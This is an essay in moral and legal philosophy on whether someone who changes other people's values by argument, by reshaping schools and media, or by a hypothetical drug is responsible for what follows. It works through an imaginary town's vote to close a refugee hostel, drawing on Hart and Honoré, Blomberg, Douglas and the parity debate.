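# Moral responsibility for changing other people's values by influence or by direct intervention

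## What does it mean to change values by influence rather than directly?

People change one another's values by arguing, teaching and arranging the surroundings in which others live and choose. In principle, they could also do so by acting on the brain physically or chemically. Philosophers disagree about whether the method matters. Someone who changes a community's values by persuasion may seem less responsible for what follows than someone who causes the same change with a drug, or someone who brings about the final outcome personally. The debate draws on work about free will, blame, manipulation and the ethics of neuroscience.

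In an imaginary town of 10,000 adults, 7,000 believe they owe help to a stranger in serious need, even when helping requires sacrifice. Ten years later, only 4,000 believe this. In one version of the story, an organiser changed people's minds with arguments in leaflets and public debates. In another, a planner redesigned the schools and local media so that residents met outsiders less often and heard less about them. In a third, a chemist put a hypothetical value-changing drug in the water. The same 3,000 people change in every version, and to the same degree. The town then votes to close its hostel for refugees, and some of the refugees who lived there spend the winter outdoors.

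All three versions end with the same distribution of values and the same vote. Any difference in responsibility between the organiser, the planner and the chemist must therefore come from how each of them changed people's values, or from something that usually accompanies that method.

### Two comparisons

The organiser used influence on the residents, and the chemist used direct intervention. Influence here means changing values by persuasion or by shaping people's surroundings, so that the change passes through their perception and judgement. Direct intervention changes values by acting on the brain without going through perception. Much of the argument over how the two compare concerns the parity principle, the view that altering minds by new, direct means is not in itself morally different from altering them by old, indirect ones.

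In another case, an official locks the hostel one night without changing anyone's values. Comparing the organiser with the official contrasts influence with direct action, which means bringing about an outcome oneself instead of leading others to do it. The central idea here is the Voluntary Intervention Principle, under which a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for the harm.

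| Agent | How the agent changes residents' values | Who closes the hostel |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Argument | The residents, by vote |
| Planner | Schools and media | The residents, by vote |
| Chemist | A drug | The residents, by vote |
| Official | Leaves them as they are | The official |

Writers often treat these comparisons as one, and the chemist's row shows why that causes trouble. The chemist acts directly on brains but only indirectly on the hostel. An objection to the chemist's tampering with brains does not apply to the official, who tampered with none. A defence of the organiser on the grounds that the residents made up their own minds may also apply to the chemist, if people under the drug still decide for themselves.

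Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for acting on values that others imposed on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts Alfred Mele's case of Ann, who acquired her values in the normal way, and Beth, to whom a team of neuroscientists has given exactly the same values. Beth endorses them on reflection, but Mele thinks she only appears to govern herself, because other people imposed her values on her. Michael McKenna replies that nobody fully controls how they come by their values, so Beth may be as responsible as anyone else. Settling this debate about Beth's responsibility for what she goes on to do would not automatically settle the question of the neuroscientists' responsibility.

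The border between influence and direct intervention is also less sharp than the town example suggests. *Why Means Matter*, a chapter on the law of interventions into other minds, defines indirect interventions as those people perceive and direct ones as those that reach the brain by some other path. But a stimulus can be perceived and still bypass thought. Douglas, in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, imagines a prison superintendent who paints the corridors a soothing green. The prisoners see the walls and become less aggressive through some brute subconscious process, without the colour giving them any reason to be calm. The paint counts as environment shaping in this report's terms, since it works through perception, but it is a poor example of influence because the prisoners' judgement plays no part.

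Douglas has since drawn the line elsewhere. In *Protecting Minds* (2026) he defends a right against mental interference, which covers some changes of mind produced by processes insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's announcement of the book adds that the change must be significant. Giving someone a brain-altering drug without consent is the clearest infringement, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and the conditioning built into loot boxes, the randomised rewards in some computer games. Whether the planner infringes this right therefore depends on the method. Pupils can judge a new curriculum that sets out reasons for putting neighbours first, whereas a children's programme that plays an unpleasant noise whenever a foreigner appears influences them without engaging their judgement, even though they can see and hear all of it.

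### What counts as a change of values

A value is a fairly stable standard by which a person judges what is good, right or worth doing. Residents could have voted the same way without any change in their values. Suppose the organiser's leaflets had falsely claimed that the hostel doubled the town's burglary rate. A resident who acquired this false belief might vote for closure while caring about strangers as much as ever, and would change sides on seeing the police figures. Another might vote for closure because of a passing wish, out of irritation after one noisy night. And if the council fined people for visiting the hostel, visits would stop without anybody thinking differently about refugees.

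Tillson (2018), in *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, distinguishes behavioural influence, which affects what people do, from formative influence, which affects the beliefs, desires and dispositions behind their actions. Schools exert both, and they need some behavioural influence, such as getting pupils to sit down, to exert formative influence. Changing values is one kind of formative influence. Tillson also counts sustaining a trait that would otherwise have died out, as watering sustains a house plant. By that standard, a planner who protects the town's existing values from erosion also influences them, even though a survey would show no change.

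The distinction limits what some of the best-known thought experiments can show. Douglas's green walls weaken aggressive impulses, but a calmer prisoner may hold the same opinion as before about when violence is justified. A verdict about the paint therefore does not apply unchanged to someone who changes the opinion itself. Over time, though, an influence on impulses or beliefs can also change values. Ten years of leaflets with false burglary figures could wear down a resident's concern for strangers until correcting the figures no longer restored it, and by then the leaflets would have changed a value.

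### Kinds of responsibility

Calling the organiser "responsible" may mean at least four things. The organiser is causally responsible if they contributed to the outcome, and blameworthy if it is fitting for others to feel moral anger at them or for them to feel guilt. They are liable if others may fairly make them bear the burden of preventing or repairing a harm. They have forward-looking responsibility if they have a duty to monitor, prevent or repair harm, which they can have without having done anything wrong.

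Causal and moral responsibility can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but blame may be out of place. Lagnado and Gerstenberg discuss Katie, who does not vote in a poll that ends in a tie. How far her staying at home contributed to the tie is a separate question from what her duties as a potential voter were. Suppose that the chemist slipped the drug into a sealed delivery to the town's water company, and that no test then available could have detected it. The company pumped the drug to every house, so it is part of the cause, but moral anger at it would be misplaced. The residents could still fairly ask it to pay for flushing the pipes, and once a test exists the company has a duty to use it.

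Blame usually requires control and knowledge. To be blamed for an outcome, as distinct from an action, an agent must usually have been aware of the likely consequences, or could and should have been. The control condition is harder to specify. Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control, and ask which type of control each type of responsibility needs. The organiser decides whether to launch the campaign, and each resident then decides whether to believe it. She has enough control to be blamed for launching it, but a duty to halt its effects requires the power to halt them, which she may no longer have if the slogans have begun to spread without her.

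Carolina Sartorio states the usual view of responsibility for outcomes as a principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: if an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the agent meets the knowledge condition, then the agent is responsible for Y. Here X is the campaign, the redesign or the drug, and Y is the town's new values. If each agent freely did X and foresaw Y, all three are responsible for Y. The principle does not distinguish between influence and direct intervention. Someone who thinks the organiser less responsible than the chemist could argue that influence tends to fail one of the existing conditions, most plausibly knowledge, or that a further condition is needed. A more modest position is that both are responsible but the organiser less so, since the principle does not settle how responsible an agent is.

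Some philosophers would reject the principle for blame. Andrew Khoury holds that people are blameworthy only for the moral quality of what they will, not for the consequences. If he is right, nobody is strictly to blame for the closure of the hostel, and we have to compare what the organiser and the chemist each willed. Both may have wanted the refugees gone and cared equally little where they went, but the chemist also willed the drugging of 10,000 neighbours, which is a separate reason for blame.

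### Wrong means and responsibility for the result

That separate charge points to a confusion in much of the debate between the claim that a means of changing people's values is less wrong and the claim that the agent is less responsible for the result. The first concerns what the agent does to change the values, and the second concerns the agent's connection to what happens afterwards. In the town, the two claims concern different victims, since the drug wrongs the residents who drink it and the closure harms the refugees.

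Using a better means does not always make someone less responsible for the result. Suppose the organiser is scrupulously honest, publishes her sources, states her aim and gives her opponents equal time. Tillson distinguishes influence as such from bad means of influence, such as lying, manipulation and some forms of indoctrination. The organiser uses none of the bad means, so suppose also that she wrongs no resident. But she ran the campaign in order to close the hostel, had good evidence that it would succeed, and could have called it off at any time before the vote. As far as knowledge and intention go, she is as responsible for the closure as the chemist is. The accuracy of her leaflets does not by itself make a refugee wrong to blame her for it.

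One reply is that honest argument leaves the residents informed, and the Voluntary Intervention Principle requires an informed choice if their vote is to relieve her of responsibility. So the quality of the means can affect responsibility for the result, but only through the residents' choice. The claim that their choice relieves her of responsibility still has to be defended, because the honesty of the campaign does not establish it.

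In the reverse case, a different chemist puts a mild sedative in the water to reduce street fighting, after careful trials have shown no other effect. Over ten years, in a way nobody could have predicted, the sedative dulls people's concern for strangers, and the hostel closes. Dosing people without their consent was a worse means than honest argument, but the organiser is more to blame for the closure, because the organiser planned the change in values and this chemist could not have foreseen it. One might object that anybody who secretly drugs a town takes on the risk of whatever follows. That seems fair as a point about liability. The chemist may well owe the cost of reopening the hostel, even if the chemist is not the right target for anger over its closure.

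### What else changes with the route

Most people at first judge the chemist in the town to be much the worst of the three. They may be right, but we cannot conclude from the original case that the direct route is the reason, because a typical drugging differs from a typical campaign in many other ways.

| Feature | Campaign of argument | Redesign of schools and media | Drug in the water |
|---|---|---|---|
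| Certainty | Low, since residents may disagree | Moderate and hard to forecast | High, if the drug works |
| Speed | Months or years | Years or a generation | Possibly days |
| Reversibility | Opponents can argue back | Slow, because institutions must change again | Depends on whether the effect outlasts the dose |
| Visibility | Open | The parts are visible, the aim often is not | Hidden unless the chemist announces it |
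| Consent | Residents can decline to listen | Opting out is costly | None |
| Intention | Usually to change minds | Often mixed with other aims, such as saving money | Usually to change minds |
| Number affected | Those who pay attention | Those who use the schools and media | Everyone who drinks |

None of these features is essential to its route. One speech can convert a listener in an evening, and a drug could take a decade to work. A difference in certainty alone can badly distort a comparison. Suppose that the campaign has a one-in-ten chance of changing 3,000 people and the drug a nine-in-ten chance, so that the campaign changes 300 residents in expectation and the drug 2,700. Anyone who then judges the chemist more harshly may be responding to the ninefold difference in risk, and would perhaps judge a very persuasive organiser the same way. Approval that the intervention itself produced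 cannot replace consent given beforehand. Beth, for example, endorses the values that the neuroscientists gave her, and the drugged residents might tell a survey that they are content with theirs.

Douglas's prison cases show how to hold such features fixed. He compares the superintendent who paints the corridors green with one who releases a calming spray into them. Both measures are announced, visible to the prisoners, lawful and free of health risks. They also match in how long they last, how long their effects persist and how much harm they prevent, and avoiding the spray is about as burdensome for a prisoner as avoiding the sight of the walls. Douglas adds another case to separate intrusion on the body from intrusion on the mind: a spray that makes prisoners with a virus less infectious and has no mental effects. He suspects, from intuition rather than a survey, that most people would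 object more to the calming spray than to the antiviral one, which would mean that bodily intrusion is only part of what troubles them.

The method can remove the very difference that makes a route matter. *Why Means Matter* argues that direct interventions regularly bypass the recipient's resistance and control, and that this is one of the differences that should count in law. On that view, a comparison that makes both routes equally easy to resist leaves out part of what it was meant to measure. Douglas finds that his spray still seems worse than his walls even when both are equally hard to avoid, so for him ease of avoidance cannot be the whole explanation. If direct interventions are regularly, but not always, harder to resist, a legislator has a good reason to treat them as a class with suspicion, but a judge of one particular chemist, whose drug the residents could easily have avoided,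 would need some other reason.

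## Does another person's free choice reduce the influencer's responsibility?

The obvious defence for the organiser in the imaginary town is that she only talked, and the residents closed the hostel. Nobody forced them to vote as they did, they knew what they were voting on, and they could have thrown her leaflets away. If somebody else's free choice breaks the link between an earlier act and a later harm, she bears little responsibility for the closure, even though she wanted it and worked for it.

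### The Voluntary Intervention Principle

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this defence its best-known form in *Causation in the Law*. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) quotes their conditions. The second person's act must be free, deliberate and informed, they must not be acting in concert with the first person, and they must either intend the harm or recklessly risk it. Hart and Honoré were describing criminal law, and they qualified the rule with "normally", which allows for exceptions. Philosophers have since asked whether a similar rule holds for moral blame.

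Some of the organiser's neighbours do not meet the conditions. A volunteer who planned the campaign with her acts in concert with her, so his vote does not reduce her responsibility. The vote of a resident who believed that the council would move the refugees to a better building does not reduce it either, because that resident was not informed. Her defence is strongest when residents made up their own minds and voted for closure knowing that people would sleep outdoors.

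Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, defended the principle by separating causes from influences. According to Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, Kadish held that a cause makes its effect necessary, whereas an influence only makes it more likely. On this view, a person could have chosen to act otherwise however strong the influence, so nobody ever causes another person's voluntary act. To justify punishing people who help or encourage criminals, Kadish argued that an accomplice's liability derives from the principal's crime and does not depend on having caused it. He admitted that the origin of the underlying conviction, that how a harm comes about affects blame, was "a bit mysterious".

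Bazargan-Forward credits Michael Moore, another legal philosopher, with the case against the idea that free choices are uncaused events. That idea is hard to reconcile with the fact that choices depend on the brain. Kadish's definition of a cause is also too strict for ordinary purposes, because a gun that jams one time in five still causes a death when it fires. Bazargan-Forward makes a similar point with two murders. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60% chance that the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. Both attempts succeed, and Bazargan-Forward sees no difference in the basis of the man's liability.

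The principle can be defended without the metaphysics. In *Novus Actus and Beyond*, du Bois-Pedain (2021) recounts how the English lawyer Glanville Williams accepted that outside causes influence human behaviour, but insisted that we treat each person's will as the prime cause of what they do when we assign responsibility. Moore's criticism does not refute that position, but the position now needs a moral justification. One possible justification is respect for the residents, since describing the organiser as the cause of the vote might seem to treat them as puppets.

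Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues persuasively that someone who pays a hitman causes him to kill, in the ordinary sense of "cause", and that saying so acknowledges the hitman as a responsible agent. We would ignore the hitman's agency only if we claimed that the person who paid him was the killer. For Gardner, both principals and accomplices make a causal difference, and accomplices make theirs through principals. Nobody can kill or torture through somebody else, so a man who hires a torturer causes the pain without being the torturer. He is responsible for his own act of contributing, which is wrong and may be gravely wrong.

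Gardner's discussion of arms dealers also addresses the excuse that somebody else would have persuaded the residents if the organiser had not. An arms dealer whose competitors would have made the same sale has still added a sale of his own. He can justify it by the sales it prevented only if he made it in order to prevent them. So the organiser could justify her campaign by pointing to a more violent rival movement only if she had campaigned in order to keep that movement out.

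### Does the influencer impose less risk?

Probability might explain the principle's appeal without any theory of free will. Influence leads to harm only if the other person acts on it and the act then does harm, so the two probabilities multiply. If a campaign has a 40% chance of producing a vote for closure, and such a vote has a 90% chance of making refugees homeless, the campaign creates a 36% risk of that harm, while the vote creates a 90% risk. Imposing the greater risk is worse, other things being equal. Bazargan-Forward accepts that this explains part of the difference between the earlier and the later agent.

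Multiplying the probabilities cannot fully explain the reduction in responsibility, because it gives the whole risk only when there is a single path to the harm. Bazargan-Forward describes a case, which he credits to a referee, with two possible intermediaries. Once the first agent has acted, there is a 95% chance that one person will take the next step, and that person would then have a 95% chance of causing the harm. There is a 5% chance that a different person will take the step instead, and that person would have a 5% chance of causing the harm.

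| Who takes the next step | Chance of this person acting | Chance of harm if they act | Risk the first agent creates by this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likely intermediary | 95% | 95% | 90.25% |
| The unlikely intermediary | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

(The article misprints the last figure as 0.0025%.) The first agent therefore creates a total risk of 90.5%. Suppose the unlikely intermediary is the one who acts, and the harm follows anyway. Many people would still regard that person, who acted last, as the main wrongdoer, even though they imposed a risk of only 5%.

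Influencers who address many people are often in this position. If an agitator speaks to 1,000 people, and each has an independent one-in-500 chance of attacking the hostel afterwards, the chance of at least one attack is about 86%. The agitator could hardly plead that the risk was small, even though no single listener was likely to attack.

### Blomberg's symmetry argument

To set risk aside altogether, we need two cases with matching probabilities. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) describes such a pair. In one case, Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and fires a handgun at him, knowing that the chance of killing him is 0.8, and Mouzone dies.

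In Testimony, Stringer again wants Mouzone dead. A man called Omar thinks his beloved died in an accident, but Stringer knows that Mouzone committed murder. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead.

Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases. By "fully" he means that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness he intended and foresaw.

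1. People are *basically* responsible for what they directly control, such as a decision or a bodily movement. It is enough that they act freely, know what they are doing, grasp its moral significance, are capable of moral feelings such as guilt, and act on values of their own, which they did not acquire through manipulation that bypassed their reasoning.
2. They are *nonbasically* responsible for a result, and for bringing it about, if their act caused it and they intended and foresaw that it would do so in roughly the way it did.
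3. They are to blame for the basic act if it is also wrong and shows ill will, indifference or a lack of concern.
4. If they are to blame for the act partly because they intended and foresaw the result, and the result follows roughly as planned, they are to blame for the result too.
5. Stringer can meet every one of these conditions in both cases. He moves a finger in Lone Killer and his lips and tongue in Testimony, and each movement leads to Mouzone's death as he planned.

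The second step takes the principle of Sartorio's that Blomberg builds on and adds that the agent must intend the outcome and that events must roughly match the plan. The ordinary case of a lone killer supports this step. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he no longer controls the bullet, which a passing bird might stop. So even he lacks direct control over the killing, and we blame him for it because he meant his movement to cause the death and it did. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the same relation would not justify blame when the causal path runs through Omar.

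Blomberg assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Khoury, for one, denies this, but that view would do little to reduce the influencer's responsibility. We would then judge Stringer only by what he willed, and he willed Mouzone's death in both cases.

The third step looks more open to challenge. Pulling the trigger is plainly wrong, but someone might have a duty to tell a bereaved man who his partner's killer is. Blomberg replies that telling the truth need not be culpable in itself, and that Stringer is culpable because of the result he intended. But suppose Stringer had promised Omar to pass on whatever he learned. If keeping the promise was right despite the danger, his act was not wrong, however much he relished the outcome, and there is no blame to carry over in the fourth step. The organiser could likewise argue that honest political speech is permissible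 even in a bad cause. That would be a better defence than pointing to the voters, but it depends on what she may say, and her listeners' freedom plays no part in it.

### Objections from free will, agency and control

Some philosophers hold that if the killing was really up to Omar, nothing Stringer did can have caused it. Blomberg thinks this conflicts with ordinary life, in which we ask strangers for directions and our asking causes them to answer. He also compares the case to a poisoning. If Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar holds the antidote, it is up to Omar whether the poisoning becomes a cause of death. In the same way, it can be up to Omar whether Stringer's words become a cause of death, but if he lets them become one, Stringer's words are still a cause.

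Another objection is that Stringer is responsible only for the *outcome* that Omar killed Mouzone, not for Omar's *action*, and that his responsibility is therefore second-class. Alfred Mele uses that term for the responsibility of a drunk driver who kills pedestrians, which derives from his earlier decision to drink. Blomberg replies that the driver seems less culpable because he was only reckless. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, nobody would think his responsibility second-class, even though it would still derive from the drinking. Stringer is like a driver who gets drunk for that purpose. Even if he is responsible for an outcome and Omar for an action, that distinction does not make Stringer any less to blame.

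The objection from control is stronger. Fred Dretske and Marius Usher point out that some causes produce their effects across a wide range of circumstances, while others do so only in a narrow range. A bullet from a steady hand is a robust cause in this sense. Influencing Omar is less robust, because he has other desires and might drive on if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that only the most robust cause of a result is responsible for it. That cause will usually be the intention of the last person to act.

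Blomberg answers with a case from Mele. Diana, a supremely intelligent being, assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will reason his way to a certain act in thirty years. The slightest change in the background would ruin the plan, but Diana knows that none will occur. If the act is a killing, she seems as responsible for it as anyone could be. Blomberg concedes that if Diana's design deprives Ernie of freedom, the case is not an example of responsibility for a *free* act. It still shows that someone can be fully responsible for the result of a fragile chain of events if they can foresee where it leads.

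Few influencers know nearly as much as Diana does. An organiser starting a ten-year campaign can only guess how her neighbours will respond, and a poor guess may reduce her blame. But her excuse is then her ignorance, and a good opinion poll would remove it while leaving her neighbours as free as before.

Joel Feinberg proposed a graded test to replace the all-or-nothing principle. As du Bois-Pedain sets it out, the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it weakens the link to whoever prompted it, whether or not the reaction is voluntary. The strength of the prompt also matters, because a person's own character explains most of the act if a slight prompt is enough, whereas the act is also attributable to the prompter if only an extreme prompt would have moved them. But needing only a slight prompt does not reduce the responsibility of an influencer who knowingly exploits a weakness,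 such as Stringer, who chose Omar for his vengefulness.

du Bois-Pedain explains why intention carries so much weight here. We usually excuse people for results they could not foresee, because an unforeseeable result gave them no reason to hold back. Somebody who intends the result already has that reason. There must still be a real project, however, as a hypothetical case from the legal literature brings out. A man who recommends a cruise to his rich uncle, idly hoping that the ship will sink, has not set about killing him, even if it does.

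### Authorisation and joint action

Some philosophers think one person can be responsible for another's free act, but only if the two have a closer relationship than Stringer has with Omar. According to Blomberg, David Atenasio requires the first person to have authorised the second to act on their behalf, and Eric Wiland requires a form of joint agency in which the second takes direction from the first. On either view, Stringer is responsible for what he told Omar, but not for the shooting.

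On both views, a gang leader who orders a subordinate to kill is responsible, but for different reasons. Blomberg argues that authority matters because it lets the leader foresee that the order will lead to a death, and that Stringer's knowledge of Omar's character gives him the same foresight. The comparison is persuasive, but it does not show that authorisation is irrelevant. Bazargan-Forward has a case in which authorisation seems to create responsibility by itself. A disabled man asks a friend to clean his front yard. The friend later drives past an untidy yard, cleans it without realising that it is the one she agreed to clean, and carelessly ruins a neighbour's orchids. The man's request did not cause her to clean the yard, but Bazargan-Forward holds that he must help compensate the neighbour because she had agreed to act for him.

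Authorisation and intended causation can therefore be separate grounds for responsibility, and either is enough. Political influence usually involves only intended causation. The residents did not vote on the organiser's behalf, and she had no authority to give them orders. If anyone in the town authorised anyone, the donors authorised her by paying for her leaflets on the understanding that she would campaign for closure. On Atenasio's view, they might share her responsibility, but she would have none for the vote itself. This is odd, because she planned the vote, and it counts against treating authorisation as necessary.

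### Extra wrongs on either side

Bazargan-Forward argues that the later person's intervention matters morally because it makes that person's own conduct worse. Most writers ask instead whether it makes the earlier person's conduct less bad.

His main example is a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker now owes the property's owners something, but only because the vandal chose to exploit his mistake. She has used his act for a wrongful purpose that he rejects and made him accountable for the result, so she wrongs him as well as the owners. The worker does not wrong her in a comparable way, since he only gave her an opportunity, which she was glad to have. If he had left the brake off and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would owe the same repairs, but nobody would have wronged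 him.

On this account, the vandal commits two wrongs and the worker commits one, but the vandal's intervention does not reduce the worker's responsibility. This may help explain the intuition behind the Voluntary Intervention Principle, since the earlier agent can look better next to a later agent who is responsible for more, without being any less to blame. Bazargan-Forward himself leaves open whether intervention also makes the earlier conduct less bad.

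The argument is least convincing in the case of an utterly reckless man who throws his gun collection out of a car window in a violent part of town. A criminal picks up one of the guns and commits murder with it. Bazargan-Forward maintains that the criminal wrongs the man as well as the murder victim, though the man would be hypocritical to complain. Even if that is right, the wrong to the man may be very slight.

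The asymmetry also holds only if the earlier person rejects the later person's purpose. Suppose a teacher gives a clumsy lesson on border control, and a former pupil cites it when he sets fire to the hostel. The pupil may have wronged the teacher by making her a contributor to arson. The organiser cannot make the same complaint about the voters, because they did what she hoped they would.

An influencer who wants the result may commit an extra wrong. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may be to blame for corrupting Omar in Testimony, because he made Omar guilty of murder as well as himself. A lone killer doesn't make anyone else guilty, so if Blomberg is right, someone who acts through other people can be to blame for more than someone who acts alone.

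The charge of corruption applies even more naturally to someone who changes values. Stringer gave Omar a fact and relied on his existing vengefulness, whereas the organiser weakened her neighbours' concern for strangers, which will also affect how they act in matters unrelated to the hostel. The charge requires that the new values be worse than the old ones. An organiser who persuaded the town to open a second hostel would have influenced people just as much without corrupting them. The charge doesn't require dishonesty, since a true and well-argued leaflet can still lead somebody into wrongdoing.

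### Why blame is not a fixed sum

The organiser's defence may owe some of its force to the idea that blame is a fixed amount to be divided, like a pie. On this view, if the residents are fully to blame for the closure, there seems to be none left for her. Blomberg rejects this idea and cites several of its critics, including Michael Zimmerman. Blomberg also cites Zimmerman's 1985 article *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* to support the view that foresight matters more than the robustness of the causal chain.

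It is more plausible that each person deserves blame according to what they intended, knew and did than that a group shares a fixed amount of it. If blame were shared that way, a lone murderer with 100 units could reduce his blame to 50 by recruiting an equally willing partner, or to one by recruiting 99. He could make himself nearly innocent by organising a large enough gang. People involved in the same killing can also deserve different amounts of blame. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality adds to Omar's blame but not to Stringer's.

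Blomberg develops the argument with a variant of Testimony called Deception, in which Mouzone is innocent and Stringer frames him with forged evidence. Many people who would excuse Stringer for telling the truth hold him responsible for the killing when he lies, although he can foresee Omar's reaction equally well in both cases. The lie may make Omar less blameworthy, since he acts on a false belief. On the pie picture, that would leave more blame for Stringer. If we reject that picture, Omar's reduced blameworthiness does not affect how much blame Stringer deserves. The lie is still an additional wrong to Omar, and people may be responding to that.

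Costs differ from blame because whatever one party pays reduces what is left for the others to pay. If reopening the hostel costs £200,000, the refugees are owed that sum only once. The organiser may therefore fairly ask the voters to contribute, but she cannot conclude from their contribution that she is less to blame.

### Does the principle cover changes of value at all?

Omar decides to shoot Mouzone, and the residents decide how to vote, but few of the residents ever decided, in the same sense, to care less about strangers. A resident reads the leaflets for some years, hears her neighbours repeat them, and one day notices that a story about a family sleeping in a bus shelter no longer troubles her. She did many things freely along the way, such as reading and arguing, but she never decided to adopt a new value.

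Hart and Honoré's formula requires a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intends the harm or recklessly risks it. A gradual change of outlook is not an act, and the person who undergoes it usually has no harm in mind. So even if the principle is sound, it can relieve the organiser of responsibility only for the closure, since the vote was an act of the required kind. The change in the residents' values is a separate result of her campaign, and no such act came between the campaign and that change. The residents' judgement did play a part, which may make the change partly their own on Feinberg's test. But Feinberg asks how much of the change their character explains, and does not relieve her of all responsibility.

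In exceptional cases, a person comes close to adopting a value by a deliberate act. A resident might enrol on a course that she knows hardens people towards outsiders because she wants to become harder. The philosopher Robert Kane also describes moments when people are torn between two options and shape their own character by choosing one. Blomberg notes that it may be impossible to give either option more than a 50% chance beforehand, in which case an influencer could not be confident about what any one person would choose. But if 3,000 people each faced such a choice independently and at even odds, she could still expect about 1,500 of them to choose the option she favoured.

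A changed value also leads to acts that the influencer never intended, and the longer the value lasts, the more of these there will be. Blomberg's argument for full blame covers results that someone intended and foresaw. He thinks that people who cause another's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence are also to blame for it, but less than fully. The organiser wanted the hostel closed. If a resident who has absorbed her views later refuses to call an ambulance for an injured refugee, the organiser may bear some blame for that too, provided she could and should have foreseen it.

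If "free" describes only the moment of voting, the chemist can use the organiser's defence, which few supporters of the principle would accept. They can avoid this by requiring that voters act on their own values, as Blomberg does when he rules out values acquired through manipulation that bypassed a person's reasoning. Only the organiser can then use the defence. But both versions of the story involve a second person's choice, so the difference between them must come from how the residents acquired the values they acted on.

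## Is it worse to change values through the brain than through experience and argument?

The organiser's neighbours and the chemist's neighbours cast the same votes, so anyone who thinks the chemist did something worse has to name a feature of drugging people that arguing with them lacks. Reading a leaflet changes the brain, as taking a drug does, so changing the brain can't be that feature.

### The argument for parity

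Supporters of the parity principle, which the philosopher Neil Levy defended in *Neuroethics* (2007), hold that old and new methods of changing minds do not differ in kind, and that only their effects and side effects should count. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz sets out the reasoning in a comment published with Focquaert and Schermer's *Moral Enhancement* (2015). Every mental state has a counterpart in the brain, so nobody can change a mind without changing the brain. A talk with a therapist, an antidepressant and an electrode all begin to work by setting off a physical process there. On this view, if a tablet and a course of lectures made someone equally generous for equally long, with equally few side effects, the tablet would be no worse.

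Bublitz accepts the premise that both methods alter the brain, but it does not follow from this alone that they are morally equivalent. A sale and a theft both move money from one person to another, but they differ morally because of how the money is moved. Two ways of changing someone's values could likewise both alter the brain and still differ morally. Critics of the chemist can therefore grant the premise, but they then have to explain what the moral difference is.

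Levy also argues from the extended mind thesis, which holds that a diary or phone that someone relies on for thinking can be as much a part of their mind as their brain is. *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, a 2017 paper on brain stimulation, quotes his view that this makes it doubtful that neurological interventions are "fundamentally different from more traditional ways of altering mental states". The paper points out that the thesis is a surprising source of support for brain stimulation, which relies on the idea that thinking goes on in the brain. The thesis also does little to help the chemist, because if altering a diary is on a par with altering a brain, secretly rewriting someone's diary may be much worse than we thought.

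Some methods that most people already accept offer parity some support. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) recounts two examples from Thomas Douglas. A habitual adulterer avoids situations that arouse his desires, and someone who feels too little sympathy for the world's poor sets up a television to show pictures that will increase it. Both people manage their feelings without argument, and neither seems to do wrong. But both choose to act on themselves, so the examples don't settle whether it is acceptable to do the same to someone else without their consent.

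### Active and passive interventions

Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer think the important difference is how far a person takes part in the change. An active intervention requires psychological or behavioural effort from the person, whereas a passive one brings about the change by itself. Patients in cognitive behavioural therapy have to work at changing their habits of thought. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes, and the current takes effect without any effort from the patient. Focquaert and Schermer treat the distinction as a matter of degree and place drugs between the two. They worry more about passive interventions because the changes may come abruptly or go unnoticed, which gives people less chance to think them over.

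Bublitz doubts that mental effort separates acceptable methods from suspect ones. Suppose a state arranges nationwide screenings of a film about Yazidis who escape enslavement by Islamic State and cross to Europe in a dangerous boat. Many viewers change their opinions on immigration, and some start helping refugees, although watching took hardly any effort. Someone who takes LSD, by contrast, may examine their altered perceptions and think about questions that now look different, and this seems to affect what the drug does to them. The film would therefore be more suspect than the drug if effort were the standard.

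He also denies that drugs prevent reflection. People can consider what a tablet has done to them, at least once it wears off, and decide whether to take another. Talking therapies don't always make it easier to accept some changes and reject others, either. Psychotherapy can alter many traits at once, and nobody can undo those changes afterwards, whereas a brain stimulator can be switched off within minutes.

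Focquaert and Schermer concede much of this. They agree that it is meaningless to ask whether an intervention reaches the mind or the brain first, and they claim only that passive methods are more likely to compromise reflection. That claim is more plausible, and it gives a doctor a reason to try talking therapy before surgery, but it is less useful for judging the chemist. If residents notice nothing for ten years, they have no chance to reflect because the chemist acted in secret, and a planner who concealed a gradual change in the school curriculum would deprive them of the same chance.

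### The senses and control

Bublitz thinks "direct" needs a technical definition, because its ordinary meaning gives odd results. If directness meant a short causal chain, watching psychedelic patterns on a screen would be more direct than swallowing a drug that produces the same visions. Light triggers brain activity as soon as it strikes the retina, but the body must digest and metabolise the drug, which must then cross from the blood into the brain.

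He therefore defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people receive through their outward senses, much as *Why Means Matter* does. He argues that the definition matters morally because people have more control over such stimuli than over chemicals, electric currents or magnetic fields. They have most control over the stimuli they notice. Even when they notice nothing, he suggests, the brain as a whole has more control over signals it evolved to process. He admits that these are partly empirical assumptions and that control is never complete. For example, people can't fully control how they react to a heartbreaking film.

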